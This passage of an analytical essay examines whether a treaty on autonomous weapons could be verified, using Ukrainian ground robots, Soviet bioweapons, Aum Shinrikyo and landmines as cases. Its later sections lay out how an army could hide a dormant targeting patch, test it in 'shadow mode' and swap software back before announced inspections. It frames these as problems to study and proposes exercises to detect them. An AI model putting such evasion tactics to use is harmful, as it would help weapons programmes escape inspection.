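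Walsh relies more on stigma in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation). He argues that bans such as those on landmines and chemical weapons have limited the use of those weapons, even though some states broke the bans or never joined them.

Russell's claim that small makers don't need autonomy has held up less well than the rest of his argument. The alleged Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar involved only ten drones, and jamming gives even an owner of that few a reason to want them to work without a link.

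He was also thinking of a different weapon. Russell (2022) describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, and imagines a million of them in one shipping container. He told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks", which he saw as weapons for wars between major powers. Ground robots fall between the two in size and price. Ukrainian units had received 1,028 of them through a state marketplace by June 2026, for about 487 million hryvnias, according to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026). That is about 474,000 hryvnias each, or some $11,000, so the $9 million that Breaking Defense gives for a new American tank would buy about 800, though most of the Ukrainian robots were probably for supply, and a gun turret costs extra. A shipping container would hold a few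 dozen at most. An army can afford thousands of ground robots, but they are too bulky for anyone to smuggle by the million, so production limits should be easier to enforce for them than for the drones Russell fears most.

Russell recounts that advocates and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons met at Tegmark's house in late 2019 and discussed a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for these weapons. It was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule would outlaw tiny drones that hunt people but leave autonomous tanks legal, and probably a 460-kilogram robot with a machine gun. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but warns that it would make machine decisions to kill acceptable in practice and that a black market would probably emerge.

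### What a large plant finds hard to hide

The Ukrainian company Trinity Robotics, which makes the Konyk One, plans to produce about 2,200 ground robots in 2026, twice its original target, according to Adamowski. The table compares a plant with that output to a workshop that makes 20 robots a year. It uses the Konyk One's weight and the average marketplace price. The figures of four motors and 100 hours of work per robot are guesses.

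| | 2,200 robots a year | 20 robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | About nine per working day | One every two and a half weeks |
| Weight of finished robots | About 1,000 tonnes | About 9 tonnes |
| Electric motors | 8,800 | 80 |
| Full-time workers | About 120 | About one |
| Sales | About $25 million | About $220,000 |

The workshop could buy its motors from ordinary shops, assemble the robots in a garage and pay for everything with donations. The plant needs suppliers who deliver every week, a building with lorries outside and a customer with a large budget. Its robots need a place to fire and trained crews, and meeting each of these needs involves people who may tell others about the work.

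Ukrainian manufacturers and officials talk freely about robot production and sales. Trinity's co-founder told Adamowski how many robots the company would make, that it sells to the state procurement agency and directly to more than 20 military units, that it was negotiating with a French manufacturer, and that it was developing a version with a turret. The Defence Ministry publishes the number of robots it has contracted and the number of new models it has certified, which had reached 67 for the year by July, according to *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). Exporters also have to advertise. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against landmines, could report one Iranian offer of mines because Iran had advertised them publicly.

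This openness is a poor guide to what a state would reveal if it were breaking a treaty. Trinity is open because it wants customers and investors, and Ukraine because it wants its allies to see what it can build. A cheating state would give no press interviews and would hide the spending in another budget.

Orders for parts are harder to conceal. Russell would require manufacturers to check who their customers are and report unusually large orders, as chemical companies do. World Economic Forum (2022) proposes similar checks on buyers of civilian drones, and adds that governments could use intelligence to detect bulk purchases of components or new assembly lines. The method suits chemicals because few innocent customers want 500 tonnes of a substance that is one step away from a nerve agent. An order for 8,800 electric motors is less suspicious, because wheelchairs, scooters and farm machines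 use them, as do supply robots, which would remain legal. If the reporting threshold were 500 motors, a state could also avoid it by dividing the purchase among 18 front companies. Gun mounts with electric triggers would be better to track because they have hardly any civilian use.

Gubrud and Altmann expect that a fully autonomous weapon good enough to matter in a war would need extensive development and testing, which a state would find difficult to hide. This is plausible for swarms that attack ships or tanks, but less convincing for a ground robot whose targeting software an army can test openly as an aid to the operator.

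### A secret that tens of thousands of people kept

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for the view that a large programme is hard to hide. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government founded in the early 1970s. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and it did make medicines and vaccines. It employed roughly 30,000 people at dozens of sites. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each, enough to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

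Pasechnik's defection in 1989 gave the West its first account from a senior insider. Suppose that each of the 30,000 employees had a chance of just 1 in 10,000 a year of giving the West such an account, independently of the others. The chance of a year without one would have been

*(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent*

Biopreparat went about 15 years without an insider exposing it. The risk that any one employee would do so must have been very low, because employees knew only their own part of the work, the security police watched them, and few could travel abroad. The number of people who know a secret is therefore a poor measure of how likely it is to come out, unless one also knows how free they are to speak.

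Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter for anthrax looks much like a fermenter for antibiotics, and nobody had the right to go inside. Russell blames the Biological Weapons Convention's failure on this lack of verification and of duties for industry. Visits to four sites in January 1991 give his view some support. The American and British experts who went left convinced that the programme was offensive, even though their hosts denied everything.

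The political scientist Robert Trager is more pessimistic in his reply to Russell, published in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that the Soviet violation did not greatly harm the other parties' security, and that major powers rely on verification mostly where undetected cheating would do them little harm. If autonomous weapons turn out to do things that no other weapon can, those powers will want either much stronger inspections or no ban. Trager would rather try to stop the technology from spreading. That approach seems poorly suited to ground robots, whose parts are already sold almost everywhere, though it might delay the spread of the best targeting software.

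Stepnogorsk resembles dormant autonomy in one respect. In peacetime, the plant kept production capacity in reserve instead of filling warehouses with anthrax, so an inspector who searched every warehouse for a stockpile could have missed the plant's purpose.

### A group that failed to scale up

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to mass-produce weapons in secret. It had plenty of money and several trained chemists, and it bought chemicals through front companies. It built a plant near Mount Fuji meant to make about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin, but the plant never worked properly. The group also planned to make about 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle and seems to have finished one.

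Small amounts of sarin were enough to kill. Sarin the group made in a laboratory killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995, members used umbrellas to puncture plastic bags of an impure batch on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

The larger effort did leave traces. People who lived near the plant complained of fumes in July 1994, and police later found residues of sarin production in the soil. After a newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, the group hurriedly hid the plant and destroyed most of its sarin. The police had had evidence for months but were still preparing a raid when the group attacked the underground.

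Aum fits Russell's argument fairly well, since a rich and determined group could kill a few people but could not build an arsenal. It does not show that a treaty prevented the arsenal, because the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force only in 1997, after Aum's attacks. Making sarin is also harder than bolting a rifle to a cart, so a group that fails at industrial chemistry might still be quite good at building armed robots.

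### Factory-made and homemade landmines

Landmines may be the closest comparison, because both states and small groups can make them and a treaty has banned them since 1997. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the latest Landmine Monitor lists 15 that still do or that keep the option. Walsh wrote in 2015 that states had destroyed 46 million mines.

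Homemade mines are still in use. In 2024 improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people, compared with 1,540 for factory-made antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025). In 2025 the figure fell to 1,530, still more than for any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Landmine Monitor lists armed groups that have produced improvised mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. In Myanmar, where both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely, mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 1,891 people in 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

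Casualties are a bad measure of production, so these numbers don't prove that banning factory production only moves the problem into workshops. Some of the factory-made mines that injure people today have been in the ground for decades, and a mine beside a village path hurts more people than one on a guarded border. Armed groups may also improvise mines partly because they can no longer buy them, which would be a sign that the treaty works.

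States that resume mine production can operate on a much larger scale than armed groups. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). An armed group making 1,000 mines a day would need about 41 years to produce as many as Poland plans to acquire.

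Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the treaty openly because they feared Russia, and 162 countries remain. As with the tank treaty, the members who wanted to escape the limits did not need to cheat. The treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, so the other members at least got a warning, which they would not get about a software patch.

Ukraine is still a party to the treaty, although it has tried to suspend it during the war. According to The National, the 2026 Landmine Monitor accuses Ukraine of using and producing antipersonnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed or dropped by drones. The 2025 edition had found signs on Ukrainian social media that both companies and individuals were making mines, so small makers can also reveal themselves by posting videos. Researchers outside government did much of this work. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine Monitor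 as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism and would like a similar body for autonomous weapons.

### What one person or a small group can build

Hobbyists have posted plans for paintball turrets that need little more than a webcam, a cheap circuit board and a few small motors. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer who had connected its voice software to a motorised rifle that aimed on spoken commands. Fighters in Syria and Iraq have built remotely fired rifles and machine guns under much worse conditions, and Robert Bunker and Alma Keshavarz collected examples in a 2016 study for the US Army. In Ukraine, volunteers have assembled attack drones at home, and soldiers build and repair robots in workshops near the front.

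Even a crude gun of this kind, placed in a window, can kill the first person who walks past, and its maker may not care if it sometimes shoots the wrong person. Limits on mass production will fail if the purpose of a treaty is to prevent every such killing.

Small makers have difficulty producing armed robots in large numbers. A turret that works on a bench also has to keep its aim after a thousand recoils, and the robot under it has to survive water, mud and jamming. A home builder often uses whatever motor or radio is available that month, so each robot needs its own adjustments and spare parts. Someone has to test every robot with live ammunition, which is expensive and loud. Only five of 13 makers passed the Ukrainian live-fire test, which suggests that even specialised companies struggle with this.

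Software does not have this limit, because one good targeting program can run on 20 robots or 20,000 and a copy costs nothing. If a state's autonomy patch leaked, a workshop could use it immediately, provided its robots had suitable cameras and computers. Production limits would still restrict the number of homemade autonomous robots, but not how well they chose their targets.

### When the workshops add up to an industry

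Large production in Ukraine often happens outside large plants, contrary to the assumption behind the contrast between a plant and a garage. The government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, counted around 300 ground-robot companies in early 2026, up from zero in 2022, according to Military Times. The ministry had contracted about 22,000 robots by July, an average of about 73 per company, though many of the 300 probably make only prototypes or parts. Trinity's planned output would equal a tenth of the total. In principle, 1,100 workshops making 20 robots a year each could produce as many as the whole industry.

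Small, scattered workshops also make sense in a country that Russia bombards. A list of them would help a treaty body count robots, but it would also help Russia choose targets. A government at war can therefore have an honest reason to withhold the list, just as it can for withholding its code.

Payments are easier to trace than buildings, because most of the robots have the same buyer. Mukhina reports that the new tender sets common specifications and prevents any maker from winning more than half of a class. This spreads production while keeping the contracts with one procurement agency. But Trinity also sells directly to units, and soldiers and volunteers build robots that may not appear in any contract. An auditor with full access to the agency's books would probably find most of the fleet but miss the robots that units had made or armed themselves.

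The ministry also says the vast majority of the contracted robots are for logistics, but gives no number for armed ones. If units put guns on 5 per cent of the 22,000, Ukraine would have 1,100 armed robots; at 20 per cent, it would have 4,400. The factory's output would be the same in both cases, so inspectors who counted only vehicles leaving the factory would not learn how many were armed.

### Counting robots does not reveal how they choose targets

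If inspectors overcame all this and established that an army had exactly 5,000 armed ground robots, they would know the largest number it could make autonomous through software, and a treaty that lowered that number would limit the damage from cheating. But they still would not know whether any of the robots had an autonomous mode, because a robot with one weighs the same, costs about the same and comes off the same assembly line.

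The number of trained operators offers an indirect clue. If an army has 5,000 armed robots but only 500 operators, each controlling one robot at a time, no more than a tenth of the robots can fight at once under remote operation. The army might expect the other 4,500 to fight by themselves. But if its robots last about a day at the front, it also needs many replacements, and it could give that explanation whether or not it had an autonomy patch in reserve.

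## Whether dormant autonomy could be used at scale before others noticed

A hidden autonomous mode on a few dozen robots would hardly change a war, but thousands of robots switching over in the same week might. The danger depends on how fast an army could switch its robots over, and on what other states could notice and do before that army gained an advantage.

### Nitze's standard

Nitze's standard, by which inspectors need only catch significant violations in time, dates from the Senate hearings on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes its purpose, which is to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This amounts to a race between three periods:

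*D + R < B*

*D* is the time until others detect the violation, *R* is the time they need to respond, and *B* is the time until the violation pays off. Woolf (2011) reports in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that Nitze claimed only "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and adds that no treaty is 100 per cent verifiable. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker extended the standard to patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. His addition suits software well, because a state might test an autonomous mode on a few robots before relying on thousands.

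Verification of the INF treaty missed 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, that the Soviet Union had transferred to three allies. The United States did not know about the transfers until early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s. Nitze could have tolerated this failure, because 72 missiles were few beside the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed.

The second failure was more serious, even though detection worked. The United States raised concerns about a new Russian missile from 2013 onward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied any violation and later deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States responded by withdrawing from the treaty in 2019. *R* can be years even when a government's evidence is good enough to convince it.

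### Whether an army must test the mode in the open

If a state had to test its autonomous mode for years, others would have plenty of time to notice. Gubrud and Altmann rely on such trials being hard to hide, but a ground robot may need fewer revealing trials than the swarms they mainly considered. How much warning others get depends largely on how far an army can test the mode while a person still fires every shot.

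An army could openly test the functions that already help its operators. What remains is the decision to fire, and engineers can test even that without letting the software fire:

1. The operator drives, aims and fires as usual.
2. The targeting program processes the same video and logs each moment at which it would have fired. It has no connection to the trigger.
3. Engineers compare the log with the operator's decisions and adjust the program.

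Tesla has tested driving software in its customers' cars in much the same way, calling it "shadow mode". The method also gives an army a lot of data quickly. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below *3/n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need 3,000 cases without a mistake. On a firing range, 3,000 live trials would be loud and slow. But 100 armed robots whose operators each make five decisions a day would supply 3,000 cases in six days.

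Armies also have recorded video to learn from. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of the Ukrainian system OCHI, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of battlefield drone video since 2022. Most of this shows people from above, so it would be less useful than the total suggests for a robot with a camera half a metre off the ground. Video from the robots themselves would be more useful, and every remotely operated mission produces some.

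None of this fully replaces a real trial. The operator chose where to point the camera, so the log gives little evidence of what the program would have done if it had searched by itself. The log also cannot show what happens after the first shot, when people scatter, dust hides the picture and each decision changes the next scene. Engineers can simulate such scenes, but simulations leave things out. In the American X-62A programme, software trained for air combat in simulation began flying a real fighter jet in December 2022. The engineers then changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

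Developers can probably use permitted trials to learn most of what they need to know about a stationary gun covering an empty road, but not about twenty robots clearing a village without operators. Gubrud and Altmann's argument still has some force in the second case. Woolf notes that a state that hides a forbidden weapon may have less confidence in its military value, and a general would have good reason to doubt the autonomous mode because he has never seen it fire.

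An experiment could narrow this dispute. One team would develop a targeting program using only simulation, recorded video and trials in which a person fires. A second team would also run fully autonomous trials. Both programs would then control robots with laser emitters instead of guns, on ground that neither team had seen. If the first program did almost as well as the second, outsiders could no longer count on detecting such a program by observing autonomous trials. If it failed badly, they would know better which trials to look for.

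### The robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres

In November 2026, several news sites reported that a ground robot from the Lava regiment, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission by itself. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* says it made the journey "without operator intervention", and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* also says that no human intervened.

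The regiment's own announcement on 28 October, which appears to concern the same drive, was more modest. According to *93% of route without operator* (Censor.NET, 2026), an operator took over for 1.4 of the 20 kilometres. To prepare the route, the regiment first sent a separate robot along it with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and engineers built a three-dimensional model from the scan. The main vehicle followed this model while its cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles.

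The battalion commander, Andrii Kopach, has since said in an interview that dense vegetation made the operator take over, and that the software can currently manage only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes on average (InternetUA, *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ*, 2026). The manufacturer Tencore has a rival claim to be first. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports the company's claim about a much longer drive. In an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had called its own first combat mission, in the summer, only "maybe" the world's first.

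The Lava drive does not show whether a robot can choose targets. It was a supply mission, the accounts of it do not mention a weapon, and the 93 per cent figure measures distance. Software that can find the edge of a road may be no good at telling a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake.

But the drive matters for the dispute about visible testing. At the front, an army tested much of what an autonomous combat robot would need, and it announced the result on social media. A treaty that restricted only autonomous targeting would permit all of it. The regiment plans to extend the technology to combat tasks, which could mean only driving an armed robot into position for a human to fire. Someone who looked for trials of autonomous robots as a warning sign would find many, most with an innocent explanation.

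### Converting 5,000 vehicles between two inspections

Suppose an army has declared 5,000 armed ground robots, and inspectors examine all of them every 90 days. Suppose also, generously, that inspectors never miss an installed autonomous mode. The army has not yet installed its autonomy patch, so all 5,000 robots pass inspection.

The next day the army sends out the patch by radio, and every robot installs it within hours. On the second day, the robots begin to fire without orders. The army still has 5,000 of them, the number it declared. It has ordered no parts and hired no workers, so there are none of the signs that would reveal a large factory.

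If the offensive lasts 30 days, it ends on day 31. The next inspection, due on day 90, would come nearly two months too late to meet Nitze's standard. The first sign of autonomy would therefore come from combat, if anyone recognised it. Suppose the robots keep firing under heavy jamming, and by day 15 this convinces the enemy's government that they are operating autonomously. It then has 16 days to respond. More jamming will not help, but it could send more attack drones against the robots or install an autonomous mode of its own, as in the earlier payoff example. Installing that mode could take as little as a day, but only if the government had also kept a patch in reserve, so Nitze's standard may be easiest to meet when both sides have prepared to break the rule.

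Inspectors could do better by spreading out their visits. If they examined about 56 robots every day instead of all 5,000 at once, they would reach converted robots the day after the update. But an army that learned of each visit a few hours ahead could put the approved software back on those 56 robots. Suppose it succeeded 99 times out of 100. The chance that inspectors would find at least one converted robot would be

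*1 − 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 43 per cent*

on the first day, and about 82 per cent within three days. These are good odds, and they depend mainly on how little warning the army gets. They also assume that inspectors can reach the robots at all. During a war they would probably have to stay away from the front, which is where an army would want the converted robots.

### What would slow the conversion

A real fleet is unlikely to be as uniform as the one in the example. Ukraine's ground vehicles cost from about $1,000 to $64,000, according to Associated Press figures cited by UNIAN. The cheapest ones probably lack a thermal camera or a computer that can run a good detector, so one patch would not work on every vehicle.

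The table uses invented figures to show a less convenient scenario for the same 5,000 robots. Fifty technicians each work ten hours a day, for a total of 500 hours a day.

| Obstacle | Work needed | Time | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that do not accept updates by radio | Half an hour for each of 5,000 | 5 days | Technicians visiting every unit |
| Missing thermal cameras | Three hours for each of 2,000 | 12 days | A large order for cameras |
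| Weak computers | Two hours for each of 1,000 | 4 days | A large order for computers |
| Untrained crews | Three days for each of 1,500 crews, 100 at a time | 45 days | Manuals, courses and exercises |

The technicians would need 21 days in total. If the crews trained at the same time, the whole conversion would take 45 days. An army could still fit this between two inspections 90 days apart, but not between two 30 days apart. Inspections are certain to catch a conversion in progress only if the gap between them is shorter than the conversion, and no practical schedule can achieve that for a one-day update.

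Crews would need training because a gun that chooses its own targets is dangerous to the people around it. They would have to learn where they can walk, how to approach the robot to reload it and how to turn autonomous mode off. An army could teach much of this as a drill for robots that have lost their link, without mentioning autonomous fire. It could also begin with 500 robots and 150 crews in one sector and train those crews in six days.

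The hardware obstacles may disappear without any secret work. InternetUA reports that ground robots usually survive only three or four missions on active parts of the front. An army that loses vehicles this quickly replaces them constantly, and each new batch can have better cameras and computers. Self-driving makes these upgrades more likely because it requires cameras and a fairly capable computer. An army could openly install both for supply runs and end up with a fleet that needed only a patch to fight by itself.

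An army could replace these guesses with measurements by sending a harmless update to a mixed battalion of robots and recording how many had it after an hour, a day and a week. Manufacturers that update robots remotely probably have such figures already. If a tenth of the robots still ran the old software after a month, a sudden conversion would be less worrying than the one-day example suggests.

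### Jamming, satellite links and the shortage of operators

An army with a working patch would still have to decide when to install it. The strongest reason is probably the loss of the radio link. If jamming cuts off 10 of an army's 100 armed robots at any given moment, the army may accept the loss, but it would be much more tempted to let the robots fire by themselves if jamming cut off 60.

Ukraine has relied on Starlink to avoid this choice. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming but can switch rapidly between frequencies. Starlink blocked Russian military use in February 2026. Tollast says Russia is now working with China on ways to block the service without the truck-sized jammers that Ukraine keeps destroying. If the two countries find a cheap method, he expects Ukraine to work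 hard on full autonomy and "probably crack the problem at scale".

The link can also fail because of a decision made far from the battlefield. The news site h.ua, which published *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026), reported in October that, according to President Zelenskyy, restrictions on Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, had stopped 2,000 of Ukraine's Bars drones. The Pentagon said it had not ordered the restrictions. Bars drones are aircraft, and the restrictions may not have affected ground robots. But an army that can lose its link through someone else's decision has a reason to keep an autonomy patch ready, even if it never intends to use it first.

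A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. Kopach wants one person to supervise several robots, and the October drive shows both why that is appealing and how far off it is. If a robot needs its operator for only 7 per cent of the way, one operator could in theory manage 14 robots, as long as no two needed help at once. If the software handles 25 per cent of a typical route, the operator drives the other 75 per cent and cannot manage even two. Better driving software would free operators' time, but firing would then become the bottleneck. An operator who supervises ten armed robots cannot study ten pictures at once, so a commander might want the robots to shoot without waiting for the operator.

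Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, describes the goal in less absolute terms. According to UNIAN, he says that AI can automate part of the sequence that leads to an attack, and that Ukraine wants effectiveness on the battlefield rather than 100 per cent autonomy. An army with that goal could always keep the final decision for a person, or could just as well automate it when doing so becomes effective.

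The Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without a link to an operator are the best evidence so far that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, and it could do the same with ground robots.

### Reasons to leave it off

Friendly fire is probably the strongest restraint on using dormant autonomy at scale. Suppose 60 robots are in autonomous mode, and friendly soldiers pass in front of each one five times a day. If the software mistakes them for the enemy once in 100 times, the robots will fire on their own side about three times a day. At one mistake in 1,000, they will do so about twice a week. Crews would soon switch the mode off, whatever their orders. The risk is much smaller for a robot far forward on a road that no friendly soldier uses, so an army might use the mode there first.

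Even advanced armies have fired on their own side with automated weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that armed forces have a reason to keep people involved in the decision to fire, because automated weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone can intervene.

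The patch might also be unreliable, and a single fault in it would affect every robot that had it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. An army that converted 5,000 robots overnight would run a similar risk, because it would never have used the software at scale. It could reduce the risk by trying the patch in a few places first, as a Ukrainian unit allegedly did with ten quadcopters in 2024, but every trial would give the enemy a chance to notice and make surprise less likely.

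The fear of retaliation depends on the opponent. An army that faces a rival with thousands of similar robots has to expect the rival to make them autonomous too, which may leave neither side better off. Altmann and Sauer are more worried about crises between such rivals, in which automatic systems might react to each other's mistakes and start a war that nobody chose. They acknowledge that this risk does not arise when the opponent has no autonomous weapons. An army would have little retaliation of this kind to fear from a militia with rifles.

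Retaliation can also push states toward autonomous fire instead of restraining them. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events move faster than people can react. He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate such decisions. A state that wrongly suspected its rival of switching to autonomous fire could therefore be the first to switch.

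An army seems most likely to use dormant autonomy late in a war it fears losing, after its links to the robots have failed and where few of its own soldiers are nearby. Converting the whole fleet by surprise on the first day of a war would bring a larger advantage, but it would require great confidence in software never tested in combat. This is a judgment about incentives, and no army has publicly decided either way.

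### Exercises that could replace guesses

Mittelsteadt presented his inspection methods as a starting point for engineers. No public exercise appears to have tested whether inspectors can find a hidden mode in an armed robot. An army could run such an exercise without a treaty and without revealing its best software.

The test would secretly divide 80 similar robots into four groups of 20. The first group would have a dormant mode installed. In the second, engineers would change only the settings that limit an operator's approval. The third would run ordinary software while a patch for it sat on a server in the depot. The fourth would have no dormant mode, altered settings or waiting patch. The engineers who planted the modes would know the inspectors' methods and have weeks to prepare. Inspectors would examine every robot from the outside, then trace its wires, and finally read its memory,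 naming the robots they suspected after each stage.

False alarms would matter as much as successful detections. If inspectors suspected 14 of the 20 robots with an installed mode and 4 of the 20 without one, they would be 3.5 times as likely to suspect a robot with a mode as one without. If they had initially put the chance that a robot was hiding a mode at 10 per cent, suspicion would raise it to only 28 per cent, enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. Even so, a modest success rate could discourage cheating, since Mittelsteadt notes that a method can help by making a potential cheat unsure of escaping discovery.

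Inspectors should not be able to tell the third group from the honest one by examining the robots, because the robots in both are identical. They might still find the patch if they could also search the depot and question its staff. The exercise would then show which of those steps worked and whether any real army would accept them.

A second exercise could measure *D* in combat. Two units would fight for several weeks with laser emitters instead of bullets, and one would have armed robots. At an hour known only to the umpires, the robots would switch from remote operation to autonomous fire. The opposing unit would report when it thought this had happened, using only what it could see, hear and jam. In some weeks the umpires would leave the robots under remote operation to measure how often the opposing unit raised false alarms. If the opposing unit usually noticed the switch within two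 days, a government would have most of a 30-day offensive left to respond. If it took three weeks, or raised the alarm just as often when nothing had changed, observing robots in combat would be a poor substitute for inspecting them.
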